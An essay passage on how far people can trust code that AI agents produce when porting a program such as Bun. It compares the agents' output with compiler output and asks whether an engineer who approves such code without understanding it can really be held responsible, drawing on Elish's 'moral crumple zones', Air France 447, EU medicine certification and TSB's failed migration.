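A compiler also has a specification, since the language definition determines what the machine code must do. Unlike most new software, a port has something comparable in the old program. But the old program can serve as a specification only while the new one is supposed to behave identically. People also have to maintain the source code an agent produces in a port, whereas compiled machine code is replaced whenever they edit the source and compile again.

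Popular compilers have many more independent users than Bun does. Millions of programs pass through them, and a bug that one project reports gets fixed for everyone. Only people who use Bun can run into a translation mistake in its code.

Even compilers don't deserve complete trust. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found using random programs. At the highest level of DO-178C, developers must do extra checks wherever they can't trace the compiled code directly to the source code.

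The comparison with a compiler is much more convincing when software can prove that a translation is correct, as it did for most of Kim and colleagues' small programs. With a proof, it doesn't matter whether the agent would write the same code again. Under LLVM's policy, a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks compiler optimisations, also counts as a strong sign of correctness. Bun's port has no such proof, so for now its unread code deserves less trust than a compiler's output.

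### Whether responsibility without understanding is only nominal

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system may take the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

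One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. An engineer who merges an agent's port and later has to repair it without understanding it could be in a similar position.

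The usual reply is that people already take responsibility on the basis of evidence they didn't produce. In the EU, a "qualified person" certifies every batch of medicine before it goes on sale. That person doesn't make the tablets or run every test. The signature is still generally seen as more than a formality, because the qualified person can refuse a substandard batch and has a professional duty to do so.

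This is a good reply, but someone who approves a port is in a weaker position than someone who approves a medicine. The people who test a medicine are trained, use methods with known error rates and can lose their jobs for falsifying a result. Agents face no such consequences, and even the best agent reviewers miss many defects. An approver therefore needs more evidence that doesn't depend on the agents' judgement, such as comparisons with the old program and tests that the agents never saw.

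Regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's failed migration, although nobody expected him to have tested the data centres himself. They fined the bank about 600 times as much, so in this case most of the financial penalty fell on the organisation.

An engineer with less authority could easily end up taking the blame for failures they had little control over. Responsibility means little if the approver has no time to examine the evidence or can't delay the merge. At the pace of Microsoft's Copilot Cowork team, no engineer could answer for each change. Brekelmans says engineers remained responsible for defining the work and judging the results. They can reasonably answer for how well they designed and tested the checks, as long as they also have the power to slow the agents down.

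The people who set the deadline and the budget should therefore sign the approver's statement too. If a manager chooses a release date that leaves no time for a security review, the manager's name should appear beside the entry for that review in the "unknown" row.
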